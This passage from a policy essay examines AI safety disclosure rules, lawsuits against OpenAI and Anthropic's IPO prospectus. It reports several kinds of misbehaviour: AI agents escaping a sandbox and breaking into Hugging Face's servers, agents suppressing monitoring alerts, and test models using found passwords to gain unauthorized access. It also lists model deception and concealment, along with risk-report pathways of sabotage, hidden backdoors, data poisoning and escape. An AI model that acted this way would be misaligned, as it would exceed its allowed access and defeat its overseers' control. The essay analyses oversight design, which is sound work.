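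The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. Only large developers face it, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the law's $500 million threshold, so the fine matters less than the embarrassment unless the state can count many violations. The same penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework.

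The safe harbor for forecasts protects a listed company that surrounds its forecast with warnings, whereas California's good-faith exception requires an AI developer to have a reasonable basis for what it said. Extra caveats help the developer only if they make the statement more accurate. The exception should therefore favor estimates published with their reasoning. For example, a developer might write that AI has sped up its research by a factor of about 1.6, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 2.0, and explain how it reached that estimate. If the true factor turns out to be 2.1, the developer still has a good defense. A bare "less than 2" would be harder to defend if the developer's own staff had doubted it.

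Other parts of the law favor vagueness. A large developer has to summarize its risk assessments, but every further statement it volunteers about catastrophic risk could be misleading. A company can also be penalized for breaking its own framework, so it faces less legal risk if the framework is too vague for anyone to prove a violation.

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex shows how this might happen. OpenAI released this coding model in February 2026 with a "high" rating for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under OpenAI's own framework this rating required safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only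 if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and its experts' opinions that the model lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with California's law.

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework was unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

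If OpenAI's reading is right, the company followed its framework, but the framework was badly drafted. Either way, the ambiguity gave OpenAI a defense that it would not have had with clearer wording. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that a company defeats the purpose of the law if it drafts ambiguously and then exploits the ambiguity. But the dispute also arose because OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the model's system card, where outsiders could read it and object, so a card that disclosed less might have avoided the dispute.

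### The lawsuits against OpenAI

The largest legal test so far concerns different statements. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a testing environment meant to be isolated, and broken into Hugging Face's servers. The California attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued it on November 16.

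The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, and that it also said it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that these statements were misleading, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint's introduction describes the assurances in general terms and does not attribute them to a system card or a version of the framework.

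OpenAI disputes the main argument of California's lawsuit. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, says that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including detailed technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

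Bonta attacks broad reassurances that lawyers might have thought safe because they contain no numbers. If he wins on this point, companies will learn that vagueness protects a warning much better than a promise. A promise like "we test under strict control" becomes false once control visibly fails, while a warning like "our sandbox may fail" is hard to prove false.

The case could also discourage candor, because Bonta relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cites the company's October announcement that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A cautious lawyer might conclude that OpenAI should have published less. Yet Bonta objects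 just as strongly to what the company withheld as to the statements he considers misleading, and says it answered his subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. Boone reports that they allege ChatGPT harmed children, gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into the product and would keep improving it. These suits concern how the company presented and designed a consumer product, so they are a weak guide to how courts would treat a rating of catastrophic risk.

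Florida had sued earlier, under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. In the complaint, its Attorney General claims personal knowledge only of OpenAI's public statements and makes the other allegations "upon information and belief". Published statements are the only part of such a case that a state can quote without first obtaining internal documents. This gives companies another reason to word them carefully, but not necessarily more clearly.

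The federal inquiry is at an earlier stage. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas do not mean that either company broke the law. Under the commission's usual test, an omission can be as deceptive as a false claim if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

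### Anthropic's prospectus

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its IPO prospectus, whose account of AI risk is subject to much stricter rules than a system card is. A company is liable for a material falsehood or omission in its IPO documents even if the mistake was honest, and the safe harbor for forecasts does not apply. Judges can still use an older doctrine, which Katten also describes, that adequate warnings can protect a forecast from liability.

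As the theory predicts, Anthropic's risk factors section was very long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which also develops AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts Anthropic's section at about 69,800 words. That is more than ten times the 2010 median for Nelson and Pritchard's high-risk companies and over four times what Meta wrote for its IPO. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, so a company without extraordinary dangers can also write a very long section.

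Anthropic warns in these pages that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. American courts have held that describing a danger as merely possible can mislead investors if it has already happened. In 2021, for instance, an appeals court let shareholders proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet over warnings that did not mention a security flaw the company had already found in Google+. That rule gives companies a strong reason to disclose real incidents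 alongside their warnings about what could happen.

Reporters mostly found the document startling, and Mills calls it "unusually candid". Mowshowitz, who read it as closely as he reads system cards, was less impressed in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He found most of it repetitious, though parts matter, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

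#### One risk in two kinds of document

Anthropic uses its own models to write most of its code and do part of its research, so a misaligned model could sabotage that work. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes how the company describes this risk to investors in its prospectus. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 breaks the same risk into eight pathways, and the phrases in the prospectus match most of them.

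| What misaligned models could do, in the prospectus | Corresponding pathways in the risk report |
|---|---|
| "undermine that work" | Deliberately doing poor safety research in general; sabotaging particular safety projects |
| "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems" | Hiding backdoors in code to help future misaligned models |
| Do the same to "the training of future models" | Poisoning the data that trains them |
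| Operate "outside of our intended controls" | Escaping from the company's computers; continuing to run inside the company without permission |
| No equivalent in this passage | Sabotaging research at other AI developers; sabotaging decisions in major governments |

It is unsurprising that a sentence about internal use omits those pathways. More importantly, the risk report assesses each pathway separately, over about 14 pages, while the prospectus passage states only what "could" happen, which would be true whether the chance were one in a million or one in two.

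Anthropic's system cards are more informative than the sentence in the prospectus. When the rating for misalignment moved from "very low" in June to "low rather than very low" in September, readers could judge whether the stated reason justified the change and hold the company to that reason. The sentence in the prospectus would have been equally accurate in both months, so readers could not have learned of the change from it.

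Anthropic tells investors in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". The ratings in system cards depend on those measurements, so readers should take the admission into account. Liability seems to have made the prospectus vague about the size of the risk but fairly frank about the company's ability to detect it.

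Anthropic also warns investors in its IPO prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. The warning shows that the company's lawyers have considered the legal risk of candor. Chakravorti objects that the prospectus treats harm to other people mainly as a possible cost to Anthropic. He found that it mentions overreliance on AI only once, in passing, and does not mention workers losing their skills.

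#### The November amendment

On November 10, five days after METR criticized Anthropic's August account of the acceleration, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say it had met its framework's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The threshold covers acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic relied on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models.

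The amendment is more informative than the 93 pages of warnings in one respect, because a developer far from the threshold would be unlikely to announce having met it. But Anthropic based its new conclusion on expectations, the ground that was hardest to check. This allowed it to change its conclusion without conceding that its August statement about current models had been wrong.

METR's criticism would explain the timing of Anthropic's admission at least as well as securities law, although a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to correct an outdated picture. Anthropic may also simply have learned more about its next models. Some investors might also have welcomed the news that the company had met the threshold. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as presenting AI that improves itself as the core of the business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals, and a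 shareholder who believes that could see the admission as a sign of progress.

#### How far one case goes

Anthropic's prospectus shows that lawyers do not always remove specific admissions when the stakes are high, but not that liability led to those admissions. Anthropic had published unflattering findings for years before any shareholder could sue over them, and a company that had always kept quiet might have responded to the same rules with 93 pages of generalities. The comparison with SpaceX does not establish whether liability was the cause, because the two companies differ in their products and histories as well as their attitudes to disclosure.

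A better test would follow several developers through a change in their legal position, as Nelson and Pritchard did. If Anthropic becomes a listed company, it will have to disclose material changes to its risk factors each quarter, and the safe harbor will cover its forecasts. Researchers could compare its system cards from before and after the listing with those of Google, whose parent company has been listed since 2004, and of any developer that is still private. If liability sharpens safety statements, Anthropic's ratings and thresholds should become more precise relative to the others'. The prediction that liability makes statements vaguer will look stronger if Anthropic's cards begin to read like the sentence about what misaligned models "could" do.

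## Which designs would resist ritualization?

The threat of a lawsuit affects how carefully a company words what it publishes. The rules on what it must publish, in what form and for which readers, may matter more. Governments have written such rules many times outside AI, with very uneven results.

### Disclosure rules in other fields

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies, on subjects from toxic chemicals to vehicle rollovers. They concluded that a policy succeeds only if two groups of people change what they do. Readers must come across the information while making a decision they already face, understand it and sometimes choose differently. The organizations that disclose must then notice those choices and respond by reducing the risk. A system card rarely meets the first condition with ordinary customers, because few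 people choosing a chatbot will come across a 319-page document. It is more likely to meet it with a regulator or a rival developer who already has to decide something about the model.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that most disclosure rules can be repaired. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that lawmakers choose disclosure because it costs the government little and offends few people, and so add another form for each new problem. People face too many forms to read, lack the training to understand them, and often can't use what they do understand to make a better choice. When a form fails, lawmakers usually respond with a longer one. Meanwhile, the company can say it warned its customers, and the government can put off stricter rules.

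Their evidence comes mainly from documents for people facing unfamiliar choices, such as mortgage papers, medical consent forms and privacy policies. It is a weaker argument against documents for regulators and researchers, who have the training and time to use them. But the point about stricter rules applies fully to AI, because a legislature that has made developers publish frameworks may feel it has dealt with the danger.

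Restaurant hygiene grades are the usual success story. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display an A, B or C from their latest inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers responded to the grades. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. They also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

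That last result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A large salmonella outbreak had pushed up hospital admissions in southern California before the grades began, and admissions later fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading. People used the grades and restaurants responded to them, but it is unclear whether anyone ate more safely. Scores also bunched at 90, the lowest mark that earned an A, which suggests that some inspectors were generous near the cutoff. A safety framework with a threshold at a speedup of 2 creates the same temptation to be generous with results near the threshold.

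Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 has a worse record. It requires companies with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. The act lists six topics that a statement "may" cover, and a company can comply by stating that it has done nothing. An official review in 2019, by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that about 40% of eligible companies were not complying. The government could ask a court to order a company to publish, but it never did so in the act's first five years. In 2022 the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees British company reporting, sampled 100 listed companies and judged only a third of the published statements clear and easy to read.

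AI safety disclosures are more like modern slavery statements than restaurant hygiene grades. Companies write slavery statements in their own words, and hardly anyone makes a decision that depends on them. Inspectors grade restaurants on a common scale, and the grades are posted where customers will see them. California and New York can at least fine an AI developer that does not publish its disclosures.

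Another problem is that companies most want to hide their worst news. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared cyberattacks that US companies had disclosed with ones they had kept quiet and outsiders later uncovered. In the month an attack was discovered, share prices fell by about 0.7% if the company had disclosed it and about 3.6% if it had not. Companies had apparently withheld the more serious attacks, though investors may also have been punishing the concealment.

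Since December 2023, the SEC has required listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. To avoid missing the deadline, some companies filed under the new heading for material attacks before they knew whether the attack was material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then head of the SEC's corporation finance division, asked companies to use a different heading in such cases so that investors could tell which attacks were material. Later that year four companies paid nearly $7 million to settle charges that they had misled investors about breaches connected to the hack of SolarWinds' software. One of them, Unisys, had described cyberattacks as a hypothetical risk when, according to the SEC, it knew of two intrusions.

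The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for confidential reports to the government's cybersecurity agency within 72 hours. Regulators generally may not punish a company based on its report alone.

AI incident rules could borrow from both. The deadline for reporting an event should start when the company discovers it, not when the company decides it was important. California's rule works this way, giving developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state. Minor and serious events need separate headings. A confidential channel probably brings in franker accounts, but the public then has to trust the agency that reads them.

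### A list of every change

When developers revise their safety frameworks, their own accounts leave most of the material changes unclear or unmentioned. The duty that Zhu proposes, to list every material change, might work like this:

1. The developer keeps every earlier version online at a permanent address.
2. Software compares the old and new texts and marks every difference.
3. Staff enter each material change in a table, with the old wording, the new wording and its direction: stronger, weaker, removed, moved elsewhere or new.
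4. Someone outside the company checks a sample of the marked differences against the table.

The software matters because many omissions are probably innocent. Zhu draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who explained NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger partly by specialization, which kept anyone from seeing the whole picture. Employees who describe a revision from memory will remember the changes they meant to make and miss the others. Zhu traced one revision for which Anthropic had published a redline. The revision made five material changes to 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, but the company's other notes failed to identify two of them clearly. A redline alone is still hard to use because it marks corrected commas as prominently as dropped commitments.

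Listing the changes between versions would take little work. The eight revisions in Zhu's main sample had an average of 49 material changes each, which would fit in a table of a few pages. METR included such a comparison alongside the two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report.

A developer that wanted to comply in form only could bury ten weakened promises among hundreds of trivial edits, or call each weakening a clarification. It could also replace the file without changing the version number, as Zhu found developers had done with nine files. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its main policy, has an itemized list of changes across four versions. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from its portal, so outsiders cannot check the list.

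The rule can address these tricks fairly simply. It can define "material", require companies to list weakened and removed commitments first, and, as Zhu does, count a change that strengthens a commitment in some ways and weakens it in others as a weakening. If the old texts stay online, outsiders can do much of the policing. The Midas Project already keeps a public log of unannounced edits to AI companies' policies.

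A company that must disclose every time it weakens a promise may promise less to begin with, or word its promises so loosely that it never has to change them. A duty to list changes therefore also needs a minimum standard of detail, like New York's requirement that frameworks describe their topics "in detail".

### Fixed fields and a short section on what is new

Cohen and colleagues found that investors missed changes in company filings mainly when companies did not point them out. A system card or risk report could open with two pages on what has changed since the last one, including worse results, changed ratings, dropped tests and incidents. The rest would follow a fixed order, so that readers could find the number of attempts on a virology test, for example, in the same place in every company's document. STREAM already lists suitable fields for chemical and biological tests.

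Allison-Hope and Wallace, who have worked on companies' sustainability reports for decades, recommend standard topics and formats, the same methods every year, and a predictable schedule. System cards are timed to launches, so developers choose when readers get the information. A separate report published on fixed dates would solve this problem.

When the SEC made every company write about risk, the safest companies filled the space with generic text. Required headings in safety reports can have the same effect, so each field should allow a very short answer, such as "no change since June" or "not tested". "Not tested" would be quite informative, and a developer that disliked giving that answer would have a reason to run the test.

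Staff may also shift their effort to topics that have a field, which is the second kind of failure Michael Power saw in audits. Or a developer may fill each field with its easiest test. Asking for the most serious concern that the other fields do not cover would help with the first problem. For the second, a regulator could require the same few tests of every developer and review the list each year. If all twelve developers have given the same answer to a question for two years, the question no longer helps readers tell them apart. It may still be useful, since companies may all be doing something only because they know they must report on it.

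### Forecasts that the next report scores

A developer that has already seen a test result can usually find a reason why it is acceptable. This is harder if the developer has recorded its expectations beforehand. Under one such design, the developer would assign probabilities to a set of clearly defined events before testing a model and deposit these forecasts with an outsider. After testing, it would publish the forecasts beside the outcomes, with a score for accuracy.

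Weather forecasters have long used the Brier score for this. If the developer gives an event probability *p*, its penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it does not. Suppose it really believes that the probability is *q*. Its expected penalty is then

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term does not depend on what the developer writes, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the developer scores best by reporting honestly.

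For example, a developer might give a 10% chance that its model will cross a biology threshold, a 70% chance that hidden instructions will hijack it in fewer than 5% of attempts, and an 80% chance that no agent will escape its test environment. If the model stays below the threshold and passes the hijacking test but an agent escapes, the squared-error penalties are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64. The average is about 0.25, roughly what the developer would get by answering 50% to everything. Readers would then have reason to put less trust in its next containment forecast.

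A company could get an excellent score by forecasting only things that everybody knows. The remedy is to put the same questions to outsiders and report how much better the developer did:

skill = 1 − (developer's average penalty / outsiders' average penalty)

On questions with obvious answers, both penalties are tiny and the skill is near zero. A developer can also avoid a bad outcome by cancelling the test, so the report should list every unanswered question and explain why it went unanswered.

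Forecasts would make it harder for developers to keep rating a risk "very low" regardless of the results. They couldn't test that rating directly, because nobody can wait to see how often catastrophes happen, and predicting test scores well is only indirect evidence of good judgment about larger dangers. A dozen questions a year is also a small sample. Still, the European code of practice already asks developers to estimate when they will reach a higher tier of risk, and scoring those estimates would take almost no extra work.

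### Identifying the model behind each result

None of these designs helps much if the model in the safety document is not the one in use. Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders could not match the documented model to the one in use at any of nine companies. They say the document should name a fixed version that customers can call, and that customers should be able to trace an answer back to the document for the version that produced it. Only two of the nine companies publish a list of which dated version each general name, such as "GPT-5", currently points to.

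A developer could give each combination of model, standing instructions and safeguards its own ID, print the ID beside every test result and return it with every answer. The developer would also need rules for when a change calls for a notice or new tests. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: a change in capability, a drift in behavior, and the replacement of a component, such as a filter.

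The drift trigger depends on a fixed set of prompts that somebody runs regularly. Suppose a model refused 95% of dangerous requests when its developer tested it, and now refuses 92%. With 1,000 prompts in each test, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.95 × 0.05/1,000 + 0.92 × 0.08/1,000) = 0.011

so the drop of 0.03 is 2.7 standard errors and probably real. With 200 prompts the standard error would be 0.025, and the same drop could easily be chance. A trigger sensitive enough to catch a small drift therefore needs a large test, or it will produce a stream of false alarms like the premature reports of cyberattacks.

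A developer could avoid retesting by splitting a large change into ten small steps, each below the trigger. Comparing each version with the last fully tested one, instead of with the previous version, would prevent this. Stopping a company from returning an outdated code is harder, because the code is only a label that its own server sends. Outsiders would have to run the prompts themselves, which several companies' terms discourage, and Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbor for public-interest benchmarking. Companies that host other developers' models also need monitoring. Six of the seven hosts in the study met three of the four criteria for hosts. They fell short mainly because they did not fully disclose changes such as quantization, which compresses a model to make it cheaper to run.

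*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) extends the same idea to auditors' conclusions, which should state the assumptions they rest on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. If developers treated their own ratings this way, any rating that relied on a filter would lapse when the filter was replaced, until somebody checked again. A repeated rating would then be much more informative, because the company could not keep it by doing nothing.

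### Writing for one reader and one decision

Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that a company should publish to help its readers make informed decisions, and that these decisions differ by reader. Investors allocate money, governments write and enforce rules, and researchers choose what to study, so one document rarely suits them all. Benchmark scores may help a customer or researcher but are unlikely to mean much to most investors. Allison-Hope and Wallace cite Anthropic's threat intelligence reports as an example of reporting with clear users. These reports describe misuse that the company has disrupted and are meant to help governments, security teams and other developers stop similar attempts.

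The developer would first name a reader and a decision that reader faces, such as a hospital choosing whether to let an AI agent read outside email. It would then ask a few hospitals which facts could change their minds, put those facts first and move the rest to an appendix. This addresses the weakness that Fung, Graham and Weil consider fatal, which is that information arrives when nobody is making a decision. OpenAI's card for its child-abuse image classifier shows what developers can report when they know the users and the choices those users face.

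Developers could easily satisfy a requirement to name their readers by listing "policymakers, researchers and the public", which is too broad to have any effect. A rule could require them to name a specific decision the report is meant to inform, and the next edition could report whether the intended readers had used the document and what they had found missing. Regulators could set an example by publishing a sentence or two whenever a passage in a safety report led them to act.

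The hardest choice is how many audiences to write for. Five short documents, each for a different audience, may be more useful than one long one, but they can contradict each other, and lawyers would have to check each one. A developer could reduce both problems by drawing all versions from a single table of results.

### Outside evaluators who can publish

The designs so far rely on the developer to report truthfully. Outside evaluators can check whether it has and, if their contracts let them, publish what it would have left out.

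In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outsiders the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic announced it had begun with METR. It gave six METR staff company equipment, workspace and use of internal tools but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

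OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI agreed to independent publication but kept the right to redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of one contract, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes another.

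| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks from early December | Four months |
| Access | "Employee-like" | A handful of models with their raw reasoning; selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | Training, tests and internal use, within set limits |
| Scope | The risks of Anthropic's models and its safety practices | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control |
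| Redaction | Anthropic can require it; METR may disclose whether it mattered | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information; Transluce may disclose whether it mattered | OpenAI can redact confidential information; Apollo may explain the limits on its work |
| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI sees the report first and can request a delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
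| Veto | None | None over the report, but no results on internal-only models | None |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging of these terms. A company's strongest models are usually used internally before release, and some of the worst risks, such as sabotage of the company's own research, arise during that use. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model, but its public report will omit the results whether they are reassuring or alarming, so readers can infer nothing from the omission. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can at least act on them.

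Transluce's contract also has a good provision that others could copy. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions, so readers can treat a refusal as evidence.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think OpenAI has fallen well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That could deter employees with something to report. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that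 no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that the program does not meet the chief executive's pledge.

#### Conclusions without evidence

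Anthropic's written terms look better, but they allowed the company to remove most of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. For that work, which began two months before the October announcement, METR had to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. A company with that power cannot block the conclusion, but it can withhold nearly all of the reasoning behind it.

Liam Byrne, the chairman of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of December 4, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on commercial grounds to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

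The redactions are not always so heavy. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions. This may be because the report's subject, whether a company's own AI agents might work against it, reveals fewer trade secrets than the speed of the company's research does.

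Two changes would make heavy redaction less harmful. A public body could hold the full text, as the European AI Office does with developers' own reports, so that someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator could check the reasoning. Redactions made for commercial reasons could expire after, say, eighteen months, when most of the secrets would be out of date.

#### How an evaluation could become a ceremony

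Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may not achieve much if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes building each evaluation around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to verify or refute and then reports on publicly. A developer could respond by making only claims that are easy to defend, so the evaluator should also be able to propose claims and to report when the developer declines to make them.

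The relationship between auditor and developer can also cause problems. Anthropic can end the arrangement, as Gyges points out, and a longer contract would only postpone that problem. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers, and an accredited body that audits the auditors. They define four levels of assurance. The first is roughly the best current practice. The second, which they recommend that the leading developers adopt soon, involves more confidential information and less reliance on what the company says. At the top level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but they think neither of the two highest levels is feasible yet. Several of the paper's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce,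 organizations that would gain from more auditing but also know best where the present arrangements fail.

Evaluators with access may also lack competence. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Repeatable tests would also let a second evaluator check whether the first was too lenient.

### What California might do next

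Two sets of recommendations for California appeared within eight days of each other in November 2026. In a Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues recommend ways to make SB 53's existing approach work. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, and gives government bodies ways to verify what the companies say. The researchers' broad priorities are to strengthen the organizations that evaluate models, make sure the state learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also say that early decisions about how detailed frameworks should be, which companies to cover, and how to sort incident reports will shape the state's oversight for years.

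These priorities match weak points seen in other fields. Incident reports need sorting because too many minor ones can hide the serious ones, as the SEC learned, and verification needs someone to carry it out.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. It would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would probably see this as the kind of direct regulation that disclosure tends to postpone.

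These are only proposals. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that neither of California's two new laws on auditors requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, whose findings a court may consider if someone later sues over harm. From 2029, AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and meet standards for independence and reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, though the audit only checks compliance. A compliance audit is much more informative if the state's standards are demanding, because a dangerous developer would find it harder to pass.

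### What the designs would cost

The change list, the fixed fields and the scored forecasts mostly need staff time at the developer, perhaps a few weeks a year. Outside evaluation takes much more labor. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny. That is roughly half a person-year for one question at one company. Examining four such questions at twelve developers twice a year would take about 50 full-time evaluators skilled enough that the developers would want to hire them.

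METR took no payment from Anthropic, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though both companies cover the computing costs. Forgoing payment protects the evaluators' independence but may not be sustainable at that scale. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine.

Each evaluator is also another place from which secrets can leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards. An evaluator that holds four developers' secrets is a more attractive target than any one of the attacks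 so far would suggest. Working on the developer's premises and machines, as METR and Transluce have agreed to do, reduces this risk but gives the developer more control over what the evaluator can see and take away.

The most serious drawback may be that companies get punished for candor. A table of weakened commitments or a list of failed forecasts could be used against a company in a lawsuit. Whether it publishes bad news anyway depends partly on what it expects to happen if it doesn't. Suppose publishing a bad result would cost a company $10 million in lost business and legal fees, and an unpublished result has a 20% chance of being discovered. Silence is then cheaper unless discovery would cost more than $50 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far below that, so nearly all of the deterrent has to come from the threat to the company's reputation.

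Raising the chance of discovery works as well as raising the fine. If evaluators with good access, or employees protected as whistleblowers under SB 53, raised that chance to 80%, a discovery that cost the company only $12.5 million would be enough. A confidential channel for early reports would also help, because companies would lose less by being candid. But such a channel can conflict with efforts to discover failures. If the state promises never to use what a company reports in confidence, companies may report their worst failures there to put them out of investigators' reach. The protection should therefore cover the report itself and leave investigators free to prove the same facts in other ways.
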